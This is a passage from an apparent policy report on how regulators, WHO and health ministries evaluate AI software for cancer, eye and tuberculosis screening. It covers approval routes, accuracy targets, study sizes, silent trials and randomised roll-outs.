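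The benefit of finding the 2,000 extra cancers is uncertain. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that mammograms find about a third of the country's 59,000 breast cancers a year, and that screening prevents about 1,300 deaths, or roughly one for every 15 cancers found. If the extra cancers were just as dangerous and as treatable, finding them would prevent about 130 deaths a year. If most were overdiagnosed, finding them would prevent very few deaths and lead to many unnecessary operations.

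The main analysis will not settle this, because the investigators plan to do it before they count interval cancers, which will happen after a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. If the committee decides earlier, it will have to rely on MASAI for evidence about missed cancers. An early decision would be easier to defend on the grounds that screening with the tool saves radiologists' time than on the grounds that it saves lives.

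### China's higher risk class

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) reviews devices itself and places them in three risk classes. Its 2021 guidance puts AI software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis in class III, the highest, if the algorithm lacks an established record in medicine. Software that only measures or enhances an image usually falls in class II. China therefore classifies retinal software that suggests a diagnosis more strictly than the United States does.

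China normally requires a clinical trial for Class III devices. In August 2020 the NMPA approved the first two retinal products, from Airdoc and SiBright. Both products flag adults with diabetes who may have moderate or worse retinopathy. A doctor still has to make the diagnosis, whereas American clinics can act on IDx-DR's result without a specialist's review.

China's clinical trial for this kind of software compares its readings with the judgement of expert graders, so like the American trial it measures only accuracy, not whether patients benefit. China's stricter class gives more assurance about accuracy in Chinese patients and closer control of changes. A new algorithm needs fresh approval, and so does retraining that significantly alters performance. The maker must renew the registration every five years.

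### Permission to sell and the decision to screen

| | Who permits sale | Evidence for retinal software | After sale | Who decides on national eye screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA | Accuracy in a clinic study, or equivalence to an earlier device | Reports of harm and malfunctions; some updates agreed in advance | Nobody; there is no national programme |
| European Union | Notified body | Clinical evaluation, which accuracy data can satisfy | Regular safety reports; AI Act duties from August 2028 | Each member state |
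| United Kingdom | MHRA, which accepts the CE mark | As in the EU | Reports of harm; new rules on updates in preparation | Ministers, advised by the National Screening Committee |
| China | NMPA | Clinical trial of accuracy | Approval of major updates; renewal every five years | Health authorities, separately from the NMPA |

Regulators do not have to decide whether a country should screen its population. The FDA can reasonably authorise a product that is accurate enough for a doctor to use on a patient who has come for diabetes care. It does not have to consider how many specialists the country has, whether patients will attend their appointments, or what else the health service could buy with the money.

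The FDA has cleared EyeArt, it carries the CE mark, and the British reviewers listed it among the three products tested in London that matched human graders on sensitivity. England's eye screening programme still does not use it for grading, because the committee has not yet seen evidence of how doing so would affect patients and staff. A ministry without such a committee has to assess those effects itself, because the product's certification does not cover them.

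## The World Health Organization, India, Brazil and African regulators

Health ministries without a screening committee often look to the World Health Organization for a judgement on a new tool. WHO's recommendations influence what donors pay for and what national programmes adopt, although it cannot permit or forbid a sale. Tuberculosis software is the clearest example, because WHO has assessed it repeatedly since 2021 and many of the countries using it also have their own device regulators.

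### The 2021 recommendation

WHO (2021) said in its tuberculosis screening guideline that programmes "may" use software in place of human readers to interpret digital chest X-rays from people aged 15 and over, for screening or triage. The panel made this a conditional recommendation and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO panels make a conditional recommendation when the right choice depends on local circumstances rather than being the same for almost every programme, so a ministry should first consider how common tuberculosis is, how many sputum tests its laboratories can run and who reads its X-rays now. WHO (2025) kept the conditional recommendation in a later guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses.

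The panel's evidence was about the software's accuracy. Its members expected the software to bring X-ray screening to more people where radiologists are scarce, a reasonable inference that did not come from a trial.

The panel had seen results for only three products. To avoid writing a new guideline for every competitor, WHO extended the recommendation to any product that performs no worse than those three in an external validation. The recommendation applies only to tuberculosis that a laboratory can confirm and only to digital X-rays taken from the front or back. WHO does not know whether it holds for film X-rays.

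"No worse" is a loose standard. When evaluators set the three products to catch 90% of cases in screening, specificity ranged from 23% to 66%, depending on the product and the population. A new product with a specificity of 45% would be in the middle of that range, but 55 of every 100 healthy people screened would be sent for a sputum test. The panel also suggested that a new product could be 10 to 20 percentage points worse and still count as "not inferior". Under that margin, if the original software found 90 of 100 cases, a later brand could find 80, or even 70, and still qualify. WHO did fix the comparison to the 2020 products. If each new brand had to match only the one before it, accuracy could fall a little with every generation.

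### Six approved products and new targets

Until 2025, each ministry had to work out for itself whether a brand met this standard. In its policy statement of June 2025, WHO identified six products that did, after the testing on FIND's closed archive described earlier. They include CAD4TB from Delft Imaging and Genki from the Indian company DeepTek, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026), a non-profit that negotiates prices for health products. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and it reminded programmes to confirm every positive screen before starting treatment, according to the announcement republished by EATG.

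A list of approved products is more useful to a ministry than a general standard, but it goes out of date as makers release new versions. Nguyen and colleagues advise programmes to record which version they use and to check performance again after any substantial update. They also say that independent testing does not replace a local check.

Two months after the policy statement, WHO set new targets for test makers in *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), which describes three kinds of test. One is sensitive and specific enough to use alone. Another is sensitive but less specific, so programmes would combine it with a second screening test. The third misses more cases but raises few false alarms, and WHO intends it for places that existing tools cannot reach.

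A screening test with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity needs to be paired with another because it flags so many healthy people. In a district of 100,000 people where 500 have tuberculosis, it would flag 450 of the ill and 39,800 of the healthy. Suppose everyone flagged then takes a second screening test with the same accuracy, and the two tests make their errors independently. If only people flagged by both are sent for sputum testing, about 15,900 healthy people and 405 ill people would be sent. The second test would avoid about 24,000 sputum tests but miss 45 more cases. Real tests would probably avoid fewer, because lung scarring or inflammation can cause false positives on both.

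WHO did not write a separate profile for X-ray software, so the same targets apply to blood tests, breath tests and software. The targets are goals for developers, not conditions of approval. A product with 90% sensitivity and 45% specificity would miss the 60% minimum specificity for a sensitive test, yet could still be no worse than the products of 2020. WHO's advisers judged the six approved products in January 2025, seven months before the new targets came out.

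Experts set the accuracy targets using models that estimated how accuracy affects the cost and the number of confirmatory tests. The expert group included staff of the Brazilian, Kenyan and Nigerian tuberculosis programmes, and officials from the Indian and South African device regulators attended as observers. The document lists better health for the people screened and less transmission in the community as the aims of screening. The targets are meant to serve both aims, but a product can meet them without anyone having measured its effect on either.

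### Prequalification

WHO prequalification checks the quality and performance of a particular product, and United Nations agencies and many countries use it when deciding what to buy. WHO began prequalifying medical devices in 2011–2012, starting with male circumcision devices. WHO (2026) announced in September that it was widening the programme to include tuberculosis screening technologies. According to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, tuberculosis software is part of a pilot and is eligible only if its maker intends it to replace human readers and WHO's tuberculosis department has already endorsed it.

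WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (2024), a draft specification from February of that year, gives the most detailed account of what a maker would have to show. WHO does not seem to have published a final version, so the pilot's requirements may differ. Much of the draft covers engineering and manufacturing. The maker documents its quality controls, defences against hackers, known bugs and every earlier version of the software. It also supplies a certificate from a regulator, such as a CE certificate or an American clearance, for the version it submits to WHO. The software should warn the user when an image is too poor to read, which would address a fault found in some of the retinal and cervical programs.

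The draft's standards for accuracy studies are stricter than those behind many published results. The maker must test the software on images that it did not use in training, from at least two WHO regions, and report results at its own recommended threshold. It must also compare the software with at least three radiologists on the same X-rays, using sputum tests to establish who has tuberculosis. The draft does not accept a measure of how often software and radiologists agree as enough evidence. It also expects studies to have enough people in each important group, including people with HIV and people who have had tuberculosis before.

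### How many people a study needs

WHO recommends at least 760 people with tuberculosis and more than 1,500 without it for a study that picks cases and controls from an archive. For a study that tests everyone who attends, it recommends more than 3,100 people in triage, assuming 10% have the disease, and more than 15,350 in screening, assuming 2% do.

These figures come from a calculation of how many people a study needs for a 90% chance of showing that the software's sensitivity is no more than ten percentage points below that of human readers. The number depends on the software's true sensitivity. A modest study is enough if this is one point below the readers' 90%, but a much larger one is needed if it is five points below, because the difference is then closer to the ten-point limit.

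| Study | Software one point less sensitive | Software five points less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Cases chosen from an archive | 257 cases | 758 cases |
| Triage, 10% prevalence | 3,070 people | 8,280 people |
| Screening, 2% prevalence | 15,350 people | 41,900 people |
| Screening, 1% prevalence | 30,700 people | 84,800 people |

The recommended minimum for archive studies comes from the right-hand column, but the minimums for triage and screening come from the left. WHO's analysts describe the five-point gap as the more realistic assumption, because thresholds drift out of calibration once a programme is running. If the software were five points less sensitive, a screening study of 15,350 people, including about 307 cases, would have roughly a 60% chance, not 90%, of showing that the software was good enough.

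The smaller study would make an acceptable product more likely to fail, but it would not make it easier for a bad product to pass, since the statistical test limits that risk at any sample size. A maker that understands this has a strong reason to prefer an archive, where about 2,300 X-rays are enough, to a screening study that might need 41,900 people and a sputum test for each. WHO, however, states a preference for the prospective study and would accept archives as a supplement.

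The calculation also covers only one population at a time. If a tenth of the people screened had HIV, and tuberculosis was as common among them as among everyone else, a study would need about 153,500 participants to include 15,350 with HIV. That is nearly three times the number Sung and colleagues X-rayed in Uganda. Tuberculosis is actually more common in people with HIV, which reduces the number needed, but few makers will run a study of even half that size.

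### Field studies and clinical utility

The draft is less firm about field studies. WHO says at least one study with the intended users in a low- or middle-income country "should be considered". The study would cover every step from recruiting people and taking the X-ray to the decision to treat, but it would not have to follow patients prospectively. A maker could read this as advice and submit only results from archived X-rays.

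WHO prequalification does not assess clinical utility, which means whether using the tool improves people's health. Under the draft, programme managers and health ministries are responsible for studies of clinical utility, and WHO considers these studies when it writes or updates its guidelines. There is a good argument for this division, because whether a flagged person recovers depends mostly on laboratories, clinics and drug supplies, which a software company does not control, and few makers would apply if each had to run a large trial.

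The maker does have to report harm after sale. The draft defines the incident rate as the number of incidents divided by the number of units sold, though makers can use another denominator, such as the number of uses. This is a sensible measure for devices that break but, like the American reports of harm, it will rarely include people whom the software wrongly cleared, so a maker could report no incidents even if its product missed a third of the cases in a province.

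According to WHO's *Tuberculosis* page, a product WHO recommends must complete prequalification within two years, where a prequalification process exists, to remain eligible for WHO procurement. If WHO applies this rule from the start of the pilot, the six approved products have until about September 2028. Purchasing arrangements are going ahead in the meantime. In July 2026, the Clinton Health Access Initiative announced prices for CAD4TB and Genki that public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries could use immediately. That month, the Stop TB Partnership's Global Drug Facility, which buys tuberculosis products for countries, also began to preselect software suppliers, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026).

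### India

The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO) regulates medical devices in India. The Medical Devices Rules of 2017 set four risk classes, from A to D, and since April 2020 the law has regulated all medical devices, including software. Software that screens X-rays for disease usually belongs in class B or C. State authorities license Indian makers of class A and B devices, while CDSCO licenses makers of class C and D devices and all imports. In October 2025 CDSCO published draft guidance on medical device software, which covers how to classify stand-alone programs and what documents to submit.

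Whether a maker needs Indian data depends largely on whether India has already approved a similar device, called a "predicate". The maker of a new kind of device normally has to run a clinical investigation in India. A later maker can argue that its product is equivalent to the earlier one, much as in the American 510(k) route. This works well for a syringe, whose performance follows from its material and design, but two X-ray programs with the same purpose can perform very differently, as the seven-country comparison of tuberculosis products showed.

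Foreign approval can also replace an Indian study. CDSCO can license an imported device without a local investigation if it has a certificate of free sale, which confirms that the product is legally on sale, from an EU country, the United States, Canada, Japan or Australia. For new kinds of device, CDSCO can waive the investigation if the product has been on sale for two years in certain countries and nothing suggests that it would perform differently in Indian patients. With image-reading software, there is usually reason to suspect a difference. The retinal software from Singapore, for example, did poorly in Indian homes.

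India also has a government body for health technology assessment, HTAIn, which can study whether a tool is worth its cost. Its advice does not bind the regulator, which can license a tool without it.

### Brazil

Brazil has the most developed rules of the countries considered here. In 2022 its regulator, Anvisa, issued one resolution on software as a medical device (RDC 657) and another on all medical devices (RDC 751). RDC 751 sorts devices into classes I to IV under rules close to Europe's, so diagnostic software goes in a higher class when a wrong decision could cause more serious harm. Makers of class I and II products notify Anvisa, while makers of class III and IV products need a full registration. For AI, Anvisa expects the maker to describe the data used to train and test the program, but it does not generally require Brazilian data.

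Since June 2024, Anvisa's Normative Instruction 290 has allowed a faster review of class III and IV devices already authorised in Australia, Canada, Japan or the United States. A CE mark does not qualify. Anvisa can still ask questions or refuse the application.

In Brazil, registration allows a product to be sold, but a separate commission, Conitec, advises the health ministry on whether the public health system should adopt it. A 2011 law requires Conitec's reports to consider evidence on accuracy, effectiveness and safety, along with a comparison of costs and benefits. Britain has a similar arrangement, in which one body allows the sale and another examines whether patients benefit. This safeguard covers only tools submitted to Conitec, and a city that starts a pilot with its own budget or a donor's may never submit its software.

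### South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda

The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) also uses four risk classes. It has mainly licensed the companies that make, import and distribute devices, and been slower to register individual products. For higher-risk devices, it has relied on proof of approval by a recognised foreign regulator. In 2025 SAHPRA set out requirements for devices that use machine learning, which bring the software more clearly within its remit, but a company licence is still weak evidence of how well any one product reads X-rays. South Africa has some of the best local evidence anywhere, including Scott and colleagues' study, but it comes from researchers rather than the licensing process.

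Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board registers devices itself and offers a shorter review to products that established regulators have approved. In Nigeria, the National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control (NAFDAC) expects an importer to supply a certificate of free sale from the country of origin. Neither regulator generally requires a local accuracy study for registration.

Uganda's National Drug Authority works under a 1993 law written mainly for medicines, so its powers over stand-alone software are less clear. Uganda's best safeguard so far has been research by Sung and colleagues on the Ugandan population.

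| | Local accuracy data | Use of foreign approval |
|---|---|---|
| India | Normally needed for a new kind of device | Can replace the Indian study |
| Brazil | Not generally required | Faster review of class III and IV devices; CE mark excluded |
| South Africa | Not generally required | Main evidence for higher-risk devices |
| Kenya | Not generally required | Shorter review |
| Nigeria | Not generally required | Certificate of free sale from the country of origin |

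### What reliance saves and what it cannot transfer

All these arrangements are forms of reliance, in which a regulator uses another authority's assessment instead of doing a full review itself. WHO encourages reliance and has drawn up an interim list of device regulators with an established record, known as transitional WHO Listed Authorities, for other countries to rely on while it finishes a permanent scheme. DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices* describes the benefits as less duplicated work, better use of scarce expertise and quicker access to good products.

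Relying on prequalification saves regulators time. A prequalification file covers factory inspections, software testing, security and the control of each update. A regulator with a handful of device reviewers would spend months repeating that work and would probably reach the same answer, because a program's code is identical in Lusaka and Berlin. The answer may differ where local conditions affect the device, and WHO's draft tells manufacturers to consider heat, dust, altitude and unstable electricity in the countries where they sell.

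Accuracy does not transfer between countries in the same way. Suppose a program correctly clears 80% of healthy people who have never had tuberculosis, but only 40% of those with scars from an old infection. In a country where 2% of people have had the disease, its specificity is 79%. In the group that Somwe and colleagues studied in Lusaka, nearly 24% had a history of tuberculosis, which would lower specificity to about 70%. The program would then wrongly flag 295 of every 1,000 people without the disease instead of 208, even though the software is the same and the foreign regulator made no mistake. More than a third of the Lusaka group also had HIV, which lowered accuracy in Scott and colleagues' data.

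WHO's draft only partly solves this problem. A manufacturer could meet the requirement for data from two WHO regions with images from Europe and South-East Asia, then sell the product in Africa without having tested it on any African X-rays. FIND's archive is better because it draws on five regions, but an average across them can still hide a poor result in one.

Even a perfect foreign assessment cannot supply a local threshold. In Manila, Carnimeo and colleagues chose a CAD4TB threshold about half the manufacturer's, which they could not have worked out from the product's place on WHO's list.

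A local check need not take years. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand tested CAD4TB under a publicly funded project to build a set of Thai X-rays for evaluating tuberculosis software. It finished the test on 11 September 2025 and approved the report on 12 November. A country with such a collection can test later products and versions at little cost. Other countries that build one should link the images to sputum results, as WHO's draft requires, rather than to radiologists' opinions, as the Thai college did.

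### Nobody's question

When regulators rely on each other's decisions, one assessment can look like several. WHO's draft calls for certificates from regulators such as the FDA or a European notified body, and national regulators then accept the same certificates. The *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025), published by the Global Fund, a major international funder of tuberculosis programmes, gives "GHTF" as the reason X-ray systems are eligible for purchase. GHTF is the Global Harmonization Task Force, a former group of regulators from the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia. A minister who sees a European certificate, a national licence and a place on a donor's list may think that three organisations have examined a product, when two may only have checked that the first did. FIND's evaluation for WHO is the valuable exception, because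 FIND tested the products afresh.

None of these organisations has to show that screening with the software makes people healthier. A device regulator decides whether the product does what its maker claims. WHO's tuberculosis department compares its accuracy with that of older products, and WHO's prequalification team leaves clinical utility to ministries. Donors and purchasing agencies look at eligibility and price. That leaves the ministry to judge whether screening improves health, but it has usually bought the software because WHO recommended it, so it may well believe that somebody has already established this.

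A ministry can easily defend using the software when X-rays would otherwise go unread. WHO has recommended chest X-rays for tuberculosis screening for years, and if the software reads them about as well as a person would, the ministry can argue that it is only replacing a missing reader. That argument applies to a programme that already X-rays people and has lost its radiologist, but not to a new programme that sends vans to people who feel well, because there the ministry is adding the screening as well as the reader.

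WHO relies on studies by ministries to revise its guidelines, but ministries use those guidelines to decide that they don't need a study. Even India's campaign could give a panel revising the 2021 recommendation only the number of cases the teams found, not the number of deaths they prevented, because no districts were randomly chosen to start later.

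## What to require before and during deployment

A ministry that has to judge for itself whether to screen can wait for a randomised trial. It can also buy the software based on accuracy studies and treatment trials, then monitor the results. Or it can start straight away and choose by lottery which districts go first, so that the roll-out serves as the trial. The best choice depends on the disease and on the care patients get now.

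### Waiting for a randomised trial

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, who wrote the 2020 CONSORT-AI guideline on reporting trials of AI, describe a growing recognition that AI needs rigorous prospective evaluation to show that it affects health. The UK NSC takes a similar view of new screening programmes. *AI as an intervention* also argues for judging a model by patient outcomes, while accepting that trials are expensive.

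The best argument for waiting is that some harms cannot be detected without a comparison group. Neither an accuracy study nor a count of survivors would have revealed the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer in South Korea. Programmes are also hard to close once patients believe that screening saved them.

Software that outperforms people on its own can also lose that advantage when people use it. *AI for social good*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised evaluations of social programmes, describes experiments in which physicians and radiologists made no more accurate diagnoses with such a tool than without it. The radiologists trusted their own judgement too much. This matters more for mammography, where a radiologist decides what to do about the software's mark, than in a tuberculosis van, where a high score sends the person straight for a sputum test.

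### Buying on accuracy, then monitoring

In 2021, WHO's tuberculosis panel recommended screening software on accuracy evidence alone. The best argument for doing so is that people die while researchers recruit participants for a trial.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for withdrawing a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in routine practice. Monitoring also needs a comparison group, which India's campaign lacked.

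### Starting in random order

A stepped-wedge trial is one way to randomise a roll-out. Every district eventually gets the software, and a lottery decides when.

Random assignment is practical in working clinics. Penda Health, which runs medical centres in Nairobi, gave an AI decision tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and J-PAL reports that those clinicians made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors than the others.

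If a health minister wants the worst-affected districts to go first, the ministry can sort districts into priority groups and draw lots within each group. The comparison ends when the last district starts using the tool, which is a more serious limitation. Three years may be long enough to see a change in tuberculosis, but it is too short to distinguish overdiagnosed breast cancers from cancers found early.

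### Delay, false alarms and what patients get now

Suppose a country has 40 districts like the imaginary one with 100,000 people and 500 cases of tuberculosis, and prevalence stays the same. If screening works, a year of it prevents 31 deaths in each district. Whether or not it works, it sends 29,850 healthy people in each district for a sputum test. The ministry can equip ten districts a year. It can equip them in any order and only monitor, equip them by lottery and review the results after three years, or first run a three-year trial in ten districts with others as the comparison group.

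| Over four years | Any order, monitoring only | Lottery, review after year 3 | Trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented, if screening works | 3,100 | 3,100 | 1,550 |
| Healthy people sent for a test, if it does not | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | 0.9 million |

The lottery prevents as many deaths as monitoring alone and gives the ministry a reason to stop if screening fails. Waiting for a trial halves the number of needless tests compared with the lottery, but leads to 1,550 more deaths if screening works. Avoiding needless sputum tests does not justify those deaths. Waiting could be the better choice if each false alarm led to a biopsy, or if many of the true positives were harmless tumours that surgeons would remove.

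The evidence to require also depends on what care patients get now. Where specialists already read the images, software can displace a service that works, and waiting mostly uses up specialists' time, so a health service can randomise clinics or days before it changes its routine. Where nobody reads the X-rays of patients with a cough, evidence of accuracy and monitoring are enough, because the software isn't replacing a reader. Where healthy people get no screening, introducing it by lottery suits best, because a new programme adds false alarms and may take nurses and test cartridges from clinics that treat people who are already ill.

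### Which gap each position suits

If nobody has compared screening with no screening, a ministry should use the evidence on treatment to decide whether to buy a screening tool before a trial. For diabetic retinopathy, the laser trials make it hard to justify leaving a group unexamined for years, so the ministry can buy a tool based on its accuracy and still randomise the order of the rollout. For a disease such as thyroid cancer, whose early forms often do no harm, the ministry should wait for a trial.

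If earlier trials established the benefit of screening with human readers, as they did for mammography, evidence of accuracy is enough as long as the software finds the same cancers as human readers. If it finds additional cancers, the health service should randomise its use, as England is doing in the EDITH trial.

If the software has succeeded in a trial in a rich country, a country with a similar programme can rely on that result after checking the product on its own patients. A country without such a programme needs to introduce the software district by district, in an order chosen by lottery. The lottery is also useful when the software's only trial in a poor country measured something like time to treatment, because the ministry can compare deaths or remaining disease between districts that have the software and those still waiting.

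### What published frameworks demand

Three guidelines cover different kinds of study. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set minimum criteria for reports of accuracy studies. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes the tool's intended use and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in live care, including how staff used the tool and what errors occurred. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* quotes the DECIDE-AI developers' complaint that researchers pay too little attention to the people who use AI. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

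All three reporting guidelines specify what researchers must disclose, but none sets a minimum level of performance. A paper on software that misses half of all cases could satisfy every item on the STARD-AI checklist.

Other frameworks cover a product's whole life. *Global application of AI-based Medical Devices*, from Harvard Medical School, reports that WHO's 2021 framework sets out the evidence makers need from development to surveillance after sale. Harvard researchers helped to write that framework. A framework from a group at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency (ITU, 2023), also considers costs and software that works without a clinician. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from a forum of device regulators, lists "sunsetting", the planned withdrawal of a product, as the last step.

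The frameworks disagree about how much to prove before use. CONSORT-AI calls for a demonstrated effect on health. *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each product's risk and using the score to guide its evaluation, so some products would need less clinical study before sale than others. For screening, such a score should count the harm of acting on a positive result as well as the harm of a wrong result.

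They also disagree about what should happen when a tool fails. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) gives ministries five tests, including whether the evidence reflects routine clinical conditions, and says that failing any one "should slow down scale-up". That is too weak a response if a tool is sending home people with infectious tuberculosis.

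### A staged standard

Whichever position a ministry takes, it needs the same checks on the product and the service around it. Each check should have a result, agreed in advance, that would stop the programme.

| Stage | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Independent test on unseen images | The developer had access to the images, or the product needs more confirmatory tests to catch 90% of cases than the country can supply |
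| Silent running on local patients | The software flags or rejects far more images than expected and nobody can explain why |
| Local threshold | Every threshold the laboratory can cope with misses more cases than the ministry has agreed to accept |
| Confirmatory tests and treatment | Samples pile up, or too few confirmed patients start treatment for the benefits to outweigh the harms |
| Checks on a sample of negatives | The sample contains more missed cases than the agreed limit |
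| Re-testing each software version | The new version does worse on stored local images and a new threshold does not correct it |

The independent test comes first because it is cheap and can rule out a bad product before anyone uses it on patients. WHO's list already provides such a test for tuberculosis software. For retinal software, a ministry has to find a comparison such as the London one or commission its own.

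Running the software silently, with its results hidden from staff, can expose faults that tests on stored images do not. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts a kidney blockage in infants. Its area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when the team ran it silently on new patients. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for this, the area under the curve was 0.85 to 0.91 in two new groups of patients.

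British hospital staff ran chest X-ray software before radiologists could see its output, and used the results to choose its settings (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) consider the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap. McCradden told the eye-care magazine mivision that her group would like silent trials, in which clinicians don't see the software's output, to become mandatory.

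Without a confirmatory test, a silent run shows how many people the software would flag but not the most important fault, which is how many ill people it would miss. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such evaluations and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Few reported checking the software's output against the true clinical status of patients at the site.

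Where no radiologist reads the X-rays, hiding the software's scores during a silent run would mean sending ill people home. The team should therefore either do the silent run in a clinic that already tests coughing patients, or offer a sputum test to everyone who is X-rayed. The second option makes the silent run a proper accuracy study, and the programme can use the same results to choose its threshold.

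### How large a local study has to be

The number of ill people a study needs depends on the expected sensitivity and the margin of error:

People with the disease = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval, takes 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or 139 people with tuberculosis after rounding up. If 0.5% of the population has tuberculosis, the team has to test 139 ÷ 0.005, or 27,800 people, to find that many. At 87 X-rays a day, the most that the Manila truck could manage, one truck would need 320 working days. If each sputum test cost $10, the tests alone would cost $278,000.

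A looser margin of ten points either way needs only 35 cases and 7,000 people, but the study could not distinguish software that finds 95% of cases from software that finds 80%. The calculation assumes that sensitivity is 90%. If it is 75%, the less favourable estimate from Uganda, 139 cases give a margin of about seven points, and a margin of five needs 289 cases and 57,800 people. WHO's draft prequalification rules set different minimum sample sizes because they test whether software is nearly as sensitive as human readers.

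### Cheaper designs and what they distort

Few districts can run 27,800 sputum tests for a study. The table compares cheaper ways of getting 139 cases, assuming the software has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| Design | Sputum tests | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test everyone screened | 27,800 | People who cannot produce sputum are still missing |
| Mix four people's samples in each test, then retest the positive mixtures | About 7,500 | Dilution hides some weak positives |
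| Test everyone flagged and one in ten of those cleared | About 10,400 | The estimate is unbiased but very imprecise |
| Test only people the software flags | About 8,400 | Sensitivity is always 100% |
| Test coughing patients at a clinic with 15% prevalence | About 930 | More advanced disease makes sensitivity look too high |
| Ask radiologists who is ill | None | Cases that do not show on an X-ray count as healthy |

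Testing one in ten of the people cleared would give an imprecise estimate of the software's sensitivity. The software would miss about 14 people, and the sample would contain one or two of them on average. If the team found none, which would happen about a quarter of the time, it would estimate sensitivity at 100%. With one case the estimate would be 93%, and with three it would be 81%.

The clinic study is the best value for a first check, since 930 patients are enough to expose a badly wrong threshold or a fault with the local X-ray machine. The sensitivity it measures is an upper limit on the sensitivity to expect in the villages. A ministry that can afford only this study should start screening on a small scale and spend the money it saved on testing people the software clears, pooling the results over several years.

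### Once screening has started

The checks on confirmatory testing can be simple. A van that X-rays 87 people a day and flags 30% of them sends 26 samples to the laboratory. If the laboratory can run only 20 a day, its backlog grows by 120 samples every 20 working days. The programme should then pause the van until the laboratory catches up. The programme also needs to follow confirmed patients to the start of treatment, because in the Moga pilot only telephone calls revealed how few people had acted on a referral.

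Suppose the district tests a sample of 3,000 people its software has cleared, which adds about a tenth to the laboratory's work. If sensitivity is 90%, the sample should contain about two people with tuberculosis, and there is only about a 1 in 50 chance of finding six or more. If sensitivity has fallen to 60%, the sample should contain eight or nine, and the chance of finding six or more is about 85%. Six cases is therefore a reasonable point at which to stop and investigate.

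False positives from the confirmatory test can distort this check. A rate of one in 1,000 would produce three false cases among the 3,000 people, more than the number of real cases in a programme that is working well. The laboratory should culture a second sample from anyone in this group who tests positive before the programme counts a missed case.

The programme should test every later version on its local images with sputum results. Suppose the current version flags 125 of the 139 stored cases, and an update flags 111 at the same threshold. Staff can lower the threshold until the update also flags 125, then count how many more healthy people it would send for a test. If the laboratory cannot handle the extra tests, the programme should keep the old version. It can do that only if its contract stops the company from installing updates without permission.

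### EVAH and the money for local studies

Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) is the main new fund for studies of this kind. Wellcome's *EVAH* describes a $60 million investment over three years by Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation to evaluate AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries. J-PAL and the African Population and Health Research Center help run the fund.

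EVAH's first call for proposals ran from February to April 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered up to $1 million for 3- to 12-month studies of how a tool works in practice, and up to $3 million for 12- to 24-month studies of its effects. If the fund made only the larger grants, it would pay for 20 studies.

EVAH asks for stronger evidence than most screening programmes have produced. In its published answers to applicants (EVAH, 2026), it accepts randomised roll-outs, including stepped-wedge designs, and generally rejects before-and-after comparisons on their own. Applicants can measure accuracy instead of health outcomes if they justify the choice, for example because those outcomes are too rare to measure in time. They can also rely on earlier validation from another country, as long as they monitor the tool locally.

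Screening software only partly fits the first call. Disease programmes such as tuberculosis can qualify, but the tool must support frontline workers in routine primary care, and radiology tools need a clear link to that care. The call also excludes narrow, single-use applications with no clear route to wider learning or integration. An X-ray van run as a separate campaign would probably struggle to qualify. EVAH wants tools that support health workers' decisions rather than replace them, whereas WHO lets tuberculosis programmes use software in place of a human reader.

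EVAH's two-year limit on grants is also a problem, because the Vietnamese tuberculosis trial took four years. A two-year study could measure whether more people start treatment, but it would need a very large roll-out to detect a reduction in deaths.

Applicants were due to hear from June 2026 whether their proposals had advanced. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative* lists no awards, and EVAH does not appear to have announced any since, so there is no sign yet that it has funded a study of screening software. In August 2026 the Gates Foundation separately committed $3.7 million over 35 months to the health charity Amref to support the deployment and adoption of AI tools in Kenyan primary care (Gates Foundation's *AMREF Health Africa*, 2026). This grant is larger than any in EVAH's first call.
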